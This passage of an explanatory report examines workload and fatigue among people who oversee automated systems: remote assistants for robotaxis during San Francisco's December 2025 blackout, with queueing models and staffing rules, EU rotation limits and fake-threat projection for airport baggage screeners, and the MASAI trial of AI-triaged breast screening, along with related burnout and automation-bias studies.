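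Agents can also make mistakes in what they approve. At Motional and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, the car often proposes a plan and the agent accepts it or suggests another. Doing this repeatedly over a shift could lead to approval fatigue. All seven companies said their software would refuse unsafe advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that agents should not rely on the car to catch a careless answer. Agents who have heard that the car will refuse bad advice may be tempted to rely on it anyway.

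### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the reply. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours of the power outage, though Waymo began recalling some cars at around 3 p.m. because its depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and agents began taking longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up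 its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. In over 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. The dark traffic lights did not cause every stop, since Waymo's count includes cars held up by traffic jams, erratic drivers and ordinary congestion. The company did not separate these from cars waiting for an agent.

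In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senator Dave Cortese's office cites reports that about 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled. That is nearly twice the number of Waymo vehicles in the area, so the reports probably counted each stop, including repeat stops by the same car. The office also cites reports that emergency responders waited up to 53 minutes to reach robotaxi companies.

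Markey's report pays a lot of attention to the delay in the connection between car and agent. For Waymo, this is typically about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines. The shortest stop in Waymo's count lasted two minutes. Cars waiting for an agent that evening needed someone to become free, and a faster connection would hardly have helped them.

Waymo did not report how many agents were working, how long they took to reply, or whether they made more mistakes as the backlog of requests grew. The outage therefore provides good evidence about delays but almost none about how the agents coped.

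The fixes Waymo reported were aimed at managing the requests. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. This seems sensible, because hundreds of cars were sending much the same request and one person can now answer it for a whole district. But cars will also cross more dark intersections without anyone confirming that it is safe. Waymo maintains that its cars handled the vast majority of dark intersections correctly that day.

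### One queue or two

Waymo's pool is a shared queue, and a simple model shows what agents and cars gain from it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose two agents each look after their own group of cars, and each is busy 80 percent of the time. The model assumes that:

- requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate;
- handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long;
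- both agents are equally fast and take requests in order;
- no car withdraws its request.

If *ρ* is the fraction of time each agent is busy, the average wait before an agent starts on a request, measured in average handling times, is:

separate queues: *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

one queue for both agents: *ρ*² ÷ (1 − *ρ*²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 1.8

If a request takes 30 seconds on average, sharing one queue between two agents cuts the average wait from two minutes to 53 seconds, because cars no longer wait for one agent while the other is idle. Sharing helps the cars much more than the agents, who still handle the same number of requests between them and are each still busy 80 percent of the time.

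Larger groups reduce the wait further.

| Agents sharing a queue | Time each is busy | Average wait, in handling times | Average wait if requests take 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 80% | 1.8 | 53 seconds |
| 10 | 80% | 0.2 | 6 seconds |
| 10 | 95% | 1.7 | 50 seconds |

In the last row, ten agents who are busy 95 percent of the time keep cars waiting slightly less than two agents who are busy 80 percent of the time, but their average pause between requests is about 1.6 seconds instead of 7.5. A manager who looked only at response times would not notice that the staff were working far above the 70 percent level that drone researchers treat as a warning. Sharing a queue gives agents more rest only if the employer doesn't respond by running the team with fewer people.

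### When requests outrun the staff

Sharing the queue does not help once requests arrive faster than all the agents together can answer them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On an ordinary evening, 16 requests arrive each minute. A blackout raises this to 30, so the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, 550 requests are waiting and a new one will wait more than 27 minutes. If each agent had a separate queue, three requests a minute would join it and two would leave, producing ten backlogs of 55, which is the same total.

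In the model, the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. A real fleet's backlog is limited, because a car that is already waiting does not need to send another request, and cars often resolve their own requests. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent replies.

Recovery can take longer than the surge. If requests fell back to 16 a minute, the ten agents would reduce the backlog by only four a minute and would need to work for well over two hours without a break to clear it. If the company stopped the service and no new requests came in, they would finish in under half an hour. If it had stopped the service after ten minutes, when 100 requests were waiting, they would have cleared them in five minutes. This is a good reason for Waymo's new alert, which could help agents as well as passengers by prompting managers to act sooner.

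The blackout also violated the model's assumption that requests are independent. Roadworks or a badly parked van may affect only one car, but when traffic lights go dark, cars running the same software all react the same way at the same time. A pool of agents covering several cities can handle a surge in one city if agents elsewhere have time to spare, though cars in the other cities may then wait longer too.

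Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are across its centres in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more agents, or transfer work to another centre. Transfers help only while the other centre has spare capacity, whereas the other two measures lower the number of requests per agent. Zoox did not say how busy its agents must be before it acts. It was the only one of the seven companies to describe reducing its service to match what its agents could handle, although Waymo had done so in San Francisco.

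### Specialists for crashes

Waymo has a separate Event Response Team for serious events, made up of its most senior agents. They respond to collisions, talk to passengers and the police, arrange towing and gather information for regulators. Agents in the Philippines do not handle these cases.

Besides requiring extra training, crashes take long enough to delay other requests, which is a practical reason to keep them out of the general pool. Suppose a lone agent is busy 80 percent of the time and every request takes exactly half a minute. The average wait is then one minute. If one request in every 100 is instead a crash that takes half an hour, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at about 23 minutes, even if the agent receives fewer requests and so is still busy only 80 percent of the time. The wait grows because everyone behind the crash has to wait until the agent has dealt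 with it. Waits would grow less in a large pool, but a few long cases could still occupy agents whom hundreds of other cars might need.

Escalation also spares first-line agents from dealing with injured or frightened people between routine questions, but it shifts the strain to a smaller group, whose members may deal with one distressing event after another. Waymo has not published the size of this team, but since half of the company's 70 agents work abroad, no more than about 35 members can be on duty at once. Specialist drone teams did worse when work came in waves, and a citywide emergency could overload the crash team in the same way. For such events, Waymo also has a round-the-clock group of incident managers who can call on more than 100 specialists.

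Other companies escalate differently. At Motional, supervisors sit in the same centre as the agents, and field staff go out to a car that nobody can help remotely. Tesla lets its agents take direct control of a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo's specialists have a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training, so regular practice matters for the reason Bainbridge gave.

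### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey asked about working hours, fatigue, staffing ratios and escalation. The seven replies differ greatly in detail.

| Company | Shifts | Breaks | Measures against fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, always away from the workstation | Training, time off for fatigue, protected reporting |
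| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes including lunch, daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questions and a manager's assessment before each shift |
| Motional | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | A fatigue programme, described only in general terms |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention, weekly reminders to rest |
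| Waymo | About 9 hours, including nights | Agents can log out when tired | A programme that assesses mental overload |
| Zoox | Not given | "Regular" breaks and lunch | Supervisors monitor performance in real time |

Aurora's shifts are the longest, though its staff average only 42 hours a week. Making staff leave their desks during breaks is sensible, since someone who stays at the screen may keep following the work. May Mobility has the most specific schedule, with 75-minute stretches of work. These would be too long for continuous watching, but the vigilance experiments do not directly establish a limit for people who answer requests.

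The companies also differ in how much control they give the agents. When a Waymo agent logs out, requests stop immediately and the system passes the work to others. This comes close to letting overseers pause the queue, which Karasek's findings suggest could ease the strain. During a surge, however, logging out leaves more work for everyone else, so a conscientious agent might not feel free to do it. Tesla's agents need a team leader's approval for extra breaks.

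Most of these policies work only if agents admit that they are tired. May Mobility removes tired agents from duty without disciplining them, and Aurora forbids retaliation against people who report fatigue. Tesla says its agents need not continue if they report symptoms, but also that "drowsy or fatigued driving" may lead to dismissal. An agent who is unsure which rule would apply has a reason not to report symptoms. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This may protect passengers, but it also gives agents more to lose if they answer wrongly.

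None of the companies gave evidence that its measures work, and none reported workload ratings or error rates for its agents. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry guidance, but Waymo mentioned no findings about fatigue. Motional said that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated that information as confidential.

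Markey's office emphasised that every company refused to disclose how often its agents intervene. None gave an official ratio of agents to vehicles either, but Waymo's published totals of 70 agents on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week give a rough figure of 34 rides for each hour that an agent works. If each ride produced one request that took 30 seconds, agents would be busy about 28 percent of the time. With three such requests per ride, they would be busy about 85 percent of the time. Agents might find the lighter workload dull and the heavier one exhausting, but nobody outside Waymo can tell which is closer to the truth.

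### Attempts to regulate staffing

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. At the end of March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and was preparing a bill on agents' location and qualifications, connection delays and reporting. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a separate bill, introduced in July, that would set national standards to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews.

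California went further with Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and which takes effect in July 2028. An early version would have required at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles, which lawmakers relaxed to one for every five, according to a legislative analysis titled *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. By July 2026, the bill instead required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), mentions neither staffing requirement. It lists a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, but that capacity is of little use if no remote staff are free to respond.

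Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio does not reflect how often vehicles request help. This objection is strong on an ordinary day. One agent for every three cars would have required 1,000 agents on duty for Waymo's whole fleet. If the existing 70 were busy 70 percent of the time, the same work would keep 1,000 people busy about 5 percent of the time, and they would probably become as bored and distracted as the drone operators with little to do. But during the power cut, even the looser ratio would have provided 166 agents for the 829 cars in the area. A company could cover both situations by training staff with other jobs to help answer requests in an emergency, provided they practised often enough.

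The final law requires companies to notify local authorities when a failure affects their fleet, send a technician when emergency officials request one, and report response times to the state every quarter. A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after such a request, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These penalties give companies a reason to plan for surges, but none of these duties address fatigue among remote agents.

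Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, reports that a revised bill from November would let Washington, D.C.'s regulator limit remote operators' hours and set the ratio of operators to vehicles. To set either sensibly, the regulator would need the figures on requests, which the companies refused to give Markey.

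## Baggage screeners who rotate every 20 minutes

European law already limits how long an airport security screener may watch a screen. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags, one after another, and decide within seconds whether each bag can go through or needs a hand search. Many machines also have software that marks possible explosives, but the marks sometimes fall on harmless objects or the wrong part of a bag. Screeners have to judge these marks while looking for guns and knives without the software's help. They often find forgotten water bottles, but bombs are extremely rare.

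### The rule and its origin

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, after which they must stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The consolidated text from the European Commission (2023) applies this limit to cabin bags, hold bags and cargo, but only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other security measures but did not change the limit.

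Screeners can do other work during the 10 minutes. They usually rotate to another post at the checkpoint, where they help passengers unpack their bags, watch the metal detector or body scanner, or search bags by hand.

The 20-minute limit is older than the 2015 regulation, and its scientific basis is weak. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) cites an airport security expert who thought the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance. Those experiments may be a poor guide to this job. In Mackworth's clock test, anyone who looked away for a second could miss a signal, whereas a bag stays on the screen for several seconds and the screener has to give an answer.

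### An hour with and without breaks

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested the 20-minute limit with 71 professional screeners from a European airport, who had an average of two years in the job. Each reviewed simulated cabin bags for an hour on two occasions, three to five weeks apart. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. Screeners had up to 12 seconds for each bag and learned at once whether they had caught or missed a threat.

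Screeners who took breaks did no better at detection than those who worked straight through, and detection did not fall in either group. The screeners' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then stayed level. They also became faster at clearing harmless bags. But the breaks did ease strain, as the screeners without them reported more distress.

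When threats were rarer, screeners caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. This makes *d′*, the usual measure of sensitivity, misleading here. It assumes that dangerous bags vary as much as harmless ones in how suspicious they look, but threats probably vary more, since some are obvious and others are nearly invisible. The researchers therefore preferred a related measure:

*d*ₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)]

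*s* is the spread among harmless bags divided by the spread among dangerous ones, which they estimated at 0.65. If *s* is 1, the formula gives *d′*. Suppose a screener catches 90 percent of threats with 10 percent false alarms when threats are common, and 81 percent with 3 percent false alarms when they are rare. *d′* rises from 2.6 to 2.8, as if the screener had improved, but *d*ₐ stays at 2.5 because the screener has only become less willing to flag bags.

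The experiment was too small to rule out a fall of two percentage points in the share of threats caught. Missing a bomb in the experiment also had no consequences, and even one threat in eight bags is far higher than the rate at any airport.

### Longer turns at working airports

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of records from screening turns of up to 30 minutes at an Australian airport. Software had inserted fake threats into the images. Detection of these threats stayed level when the work was slow, but fell over time when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the median pace.

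Later accounts differ on how far detection fell. Buser puts the fall at about two percentage points, while *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a fall from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and to 87 percent after 30. By the second set of figures, the share of fake threats that screeners missed more than doubled, mostly after the 20-minute mark, which would support the present limit at busy times. Meuter and Lacherez had no record of false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners had become worse at recognising threats or only more reluctant to stop a bag.

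Buser and colleagues then ran their own four-month trial at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to either the usual 20-minute turns or turns of up to an hour, which screeners could end early if they felt tired. Both groups worked in a separate room close to the checkpoint.

| | Turns of up to 60 minutes | Turns of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average length of a turn | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
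| Fake threats caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant. Within the longer turns, however, detection followed the Australian pattern, staying steady at low and average workloads but falling over time when the workload was high, as it was for about 15 percent of images. Screeners also sped up and sent fewer bags for a search as a turn went on. This looks more like hurrying than a loss of ability, though the records did not separate false alarms from bags that contained something forbidden.

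The trial may make long turns look safer than they are. Screeners who felt tired could leave, so those still working after 50 minutes may have been the ones coping best. Screeners recorded stopping for their own reasons in only 129 of 1,170 sessions, which limits this bias but does not remove it. The groups were also so small that the trial could have missed a real difference of about four percentage points in detection.

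Screeners on longer turns reported more engagement than the others and no more distress or worry. The laboratory result may differ because the laboratory group had to work for the full hour, while the airport group chose when to stop, usually well before then. Karasek associated that sort of control with lower strain. The screeners said afterwards that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow 30 to 40 minutes if trials elsewhere give similar results.

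Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in threat detection as the length of the turn, the workload, the date and the time of day combined. An airport might therefore catch more threats by improving how it selects and trains screeners than by changing the rota.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* lists this trial as one of only four real-world studies of the vigilance decrement. Two of the others involved radar operators, and only one of those found a decline.

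### Why the results differ

The pace of work explains the results better than experience or the frequency of threats. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) gave novices an hour of simulated screening with different break schedules and found no difference in performance. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger found a similar result with professionals. Rare threats alone do not seem to cause a decline. In the four-month trial, only about 2 percent of images contained a fake threat, and detection did not decline at ordinary workloads.

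At both airports, detection fell over time only when images came quickly. In the laboratory, screeners could move through the images at their own speed. Judging by the trial's figures, screeners on longer turns saw roughly seven images a minute. At 3.6 seconds each, they spent about 25 seconds of every minute deciding. The gaps between bags may have helped them in the same way that 30-second pauses helped people in Jenkins's 1958 experiment. A long queue of passengers removes those gaps. If so, the European rule's exception for interrupted flows makes sense, although a limit based on the number of images might fit the evidence better than one based only on minutes.

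### Fake threats

The detection figures at both airports came from threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the software shows screeners a message when they have caught or missed a fake, and also when an alarm did not involve one, in which case the bag may hold a real threat. The idea predates its use at airports. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

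Airports use the fakes partly to keep screeners alert, and experiments give some indirect support for this. *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a video surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but 25 percent when threats were more frequent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people detected fewer targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did.

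But when only 1 to 4 percent of bags contain fakes, threats are still about as rare as in the harder of those two conditions, so any gain from frequency alone is probably modest. The immediate feedback may matter more, since it shows screeners that somebody will notice a miss. A direct test would send undercover testers through with real weapons and compare the number screeners catch with the fakes switched on and off.

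There is stronger evidence that the fakes also measure how good each screener is. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined four years of records from one airport, with 1.2 million fake threats and 1,194 undercover tests. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also caught more of the real items in the undercover tests. Screeners found about 80 percent of those real items and a higher share of the fakes, so the fakes were easier to spot.

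Scoring a screener fairly requires many fakes. According to Buser, about 92 per screener were enough for moderate reliability (0.7, where 1 means no measurement error) in the first six months. By the last six months, it took 205, apparently because screeners had become familiar with the images and nearly all screeners scored well. The average screener saw 345 fakes in half a year, so collecting enough for that reliability would have taken about seven weeks at first and more than 15 by the end. Airports can slow this loss of reliability by replacing some of the images every year.

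Buser also cites a study in which about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. A screener may recognise such a fake by its odd edges instead of by the weapon. Detection rates based on fakes could therefore understate how much detection declines over a long turn, because a tired screener might still catch a clumsy fake but miss a well-hidden knife.

### What rotation costs

Under the 20-minute rule, an X-ray post with a constant flow of bags needs one and a half screeners, because each may review images for only 20 minutes in every 30. If the limit were 40 minutes, then 10 minutes away from the screen, the post would need one and a quarter. The extra staffing hardly matters at an ordinary checkpoint, because the other posts need staff anyway and people can change places.

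Handing over is also quick. Each bag is a separate case that takes a few seconds, so the next screener can start with the next image. A control-room operator taking over first has to learn what the plant has been doing. Rotating every 20 minutes would be much harder for overseers whose cases take longer than that.

The European rule forbids only reviewing images during the 10 minutes, so an airport can comply by moving a screener to watch the metal detector. These studies don't show whether rotation helps when the next post also involves watching, because none of them compared different kinds of work between turns. The laboratory group had real breaks, and in the airport trial both groups either took a break or moved to another post. Warm's data-entry experiment suggests that switching to demanding work may not give screeners much rest, though searching bags and talking to passengers at least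 add movement and variety.

Some airports are considering having screeners do nothing but review images for several hours a day. These screeners would lose the variety that rotation provides, and Buser recommends studying what rotation contributes before airports adopt this.

### Screening from another room

Airports that move screeners away from the checkpoint have the strongest reason to want longer turns. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, noted that rotation is harder to organise in remote screening and that the strict 10-minute gap can be hard to keep. If the walk takes three minutes each way, screeners walk for 18 minutes per hour of screening with 20-minute turns, and for nine minutes with 40-minute turns.

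A separate room is quieter, which may help screeners concentrate. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reported that the success rate in a Brussels pilot programme rose by 16 percent. A press report of one airport's pilot is weak evidence, and the four-month trial cannot confirm the result because both of its groups worked remotely.

Remote screening also lets an airport keep its screeners busier, because each one is no longer tied to a particular X-ray machine. The airport then needs fewer screeners, but they could lose the gaps between bags and face the high workload at which detection fell during long turns. An airport that wanted both savings would need to limit both the number of images each screener receives per minute and the length of each turn.

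## Breast screening with one reader or two, chosen by AI

Like baggage screeners, radiologists who read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) look through one set of images after another, nearly all of them normal. They usually decide within a minute whether a woman may need more tests. One screener reviews each bag, but most organised European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A large Swedish trial tested whether software could pick out the few mammograms that need a second reader.

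### Two readers for every mammogram

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes breast screening in Norway, where two radiologists separately rate each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a 2 or higher, two or three radiologists discuss the images at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman. Around Malmö in Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, an arrangement that encouraged social loafing in some experiments.

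The second reader of a mammogram rarely finds a cancer that the first missed. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of people to do these second readings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the United Kingdom's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30 percent and cite a forecast of 40 percent by 2028.

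### The MASAI trial

Lång and colleagues ran their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their X-rays. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale designed so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

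Sixteen radiologists did all the reading, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks. The software flagged the riskiest 1 percent of mammograms, and the radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could send any difficult case to a consensus meeting.

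Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported what the radiologists found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

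| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, found 29 percent more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20 percent. They fell by 12 percent, with a margin of error from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. Many Swedish regions have since begun to adopt the method.

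The extra cancers are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and chance could explain that drop of 11. Some of the 76 would presumably have shown up at a later screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. However, radiologists did not find more of the low-grade early cancers that are most likely to be harmless.

MASAI also removed most second readings at the same time as it gave radiologists risk scores and marks. Removing readers is very unlikely to have increased detection, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. No group had both AI support and two readers for everyone, so nobody knows how many more cancers the missing second readers would have found. For a short-staffed programme, the trial is good evidence that the whole package works at least as well as two unaided readers.

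### Where a second reader helps most

Lång and colleagues' figures for the first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group, show why it makes sense to concentrate second readings.

| AI risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Mammograms with a score of 10 made up 7 percent of the total and contained 85 percent of the cancers found. If any reader misses one cancer in ten, whatever the score, a second reader would come across about seven cancers missed by the first in 1,000 readings at a score of 10, compared with one in about 9,000 readings at lower scores.

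This calculation makes the method look better than it is, because it includes only cancers that somebody found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same software on past mammograms from Norway. The software scored 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening as 10, but only 45 percent of interval cancers, and a newer version was no better on these. More than half of the women with interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. Lång and colleagues cite estimates that only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers look highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, so in many cases a second reader would probably have seen nothing either.

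### Fewer readings do not prove less strain

The MASAI trial counted readings but did not measure how long they took, and its planned outcomes did not include ratings of workload, fatigue or stress. Lång and colleagues estimated that, among the first 80,000 women, one radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour would have needed 4.6 months less for the AI group than for the control group.

AI also changed how often radiologists encountered cancer as they worked through a list. Without AI, about one mammogram in 200 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the AI group, the radiologists had separate lists for single and double reading. About one mammogram in 1,000 on the single-reading list led to a diagnosis, compared with one in 14 on the double-reading list. Working through the single-reading list is closer to the task in the vigilance experiments, and there is no second reader to catch a lapse.

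The second list concentrates the difficult cases, which Hovda and colleagues expect to take longer. In *Radiologist burnout*, Parikh and Lexa (2026) argue, without giving measurements, that normal images remind radiologists what healthy anatomy looks like and that reading only complex cases all day may be stressful. A department could have radiologists alternate between the two lists, but MASAI did not test any particular schedule.

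Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and send more cases to consensus meetings. The share of mammograms that went to a meeting was almost the same with AI (3.8 percent) as without it (3.7 percent). But the AI group had about half as many initial readings, so each reading led to a meeting nearly twice as often. This is partly because a case that both readers wanted to discuss counted only once. The rest of the difference may partly reflect marks that needed a second opinion and lone readers who wanted to share the decision. The steady rate of meetings is therefore weak evidence that reading alone caused no worry.

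Even a large cut in readings may free only a small part of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues estimated that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend about 9 percent of their working time reading screening mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 4.5 percent. If the share of women recalled rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra appointments would take more time than AI saved. In MASAI, however, AI saved about 800 hours of reading and added only 83 hours of appointments, assuming Hovda and colleagues' rates of one minute per reading and one hour per recalled woman.

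Employers also decide what happens to the time saved. Gommers, quoted by the medical journal AJMC, hoped that radiologists would spend it on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. That would help patients, but a radiologist who swaps an hour of normal mammograms for an hour of complicated cases may go home more tired. If managers raise reading targets instead, the radiologist gains nothing. Parikh and Lexa similarly argue that AI only delays the problem if the workload still exceeds what a radiologist can manage.

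### AI use and burnout

A survey found slightly more burnout among radiologists who often used AI. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, invited 7,520 radiologists across China to answer an anonymous questionnaire in 2023, and 6,726 did. They counted radiologists as burnt out if they scored high for emotional exhaustion or for detachment from patients on the widely used Maslach Burnout Inventory.

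Of the radiologists who used AI regularly or consistently, 42.9 percent were burnt out, compared with 37.3 percent of the others. But the AI users also worked longer hours (a median of 45 a week against 40) and read more images (131 a day against 100). After Liu and colleagues weighted the answers to make the two groups comparable, the gap shrank, with rates of 40.9 and 38.6 percent. In their main analysis, AI users had 20 percent higher odds of burnout (margin of error 10 to 30 percent). The odds rose with use, from 17 percent higher for regular users to 39 percent higher for consistent users. The link was strongest among radiologists who knew little about AI or had little confidence in it.

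A gap of 2.3 percentage points is small, and a survey taken at one time cannot show whether AI use or exhaustion came first. Overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI, and exhausted radiologists may rely on it more. More than half of the radiologists worked mainly with CT scans, and Liu and colleagues note that in diagnosis, unlike screening, AI can make abnormal images take longer to read. The results may not apply to mammography screening for this reason.

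In a second Chinese survey described by Parikh and Lexa, Fang and colleagues found the opposite, that radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Both findings could be right if AI is tiring at first and becomes easier with practice, or if people who dislike it stop using it. Parikh and Lexa judged the evidence on burnout inconclusive. They also cite a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled comparable studies.

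### When the AI is wrong

AI can also mislead the people it is meant to help. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

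| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of these drops is a poor guide to real screening, because no patient's care depended on the answers and a rating could be wrong by one category without changing what a doctor would do next. But even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, which surprised Dratsch, according to RSNA, a radiology society.

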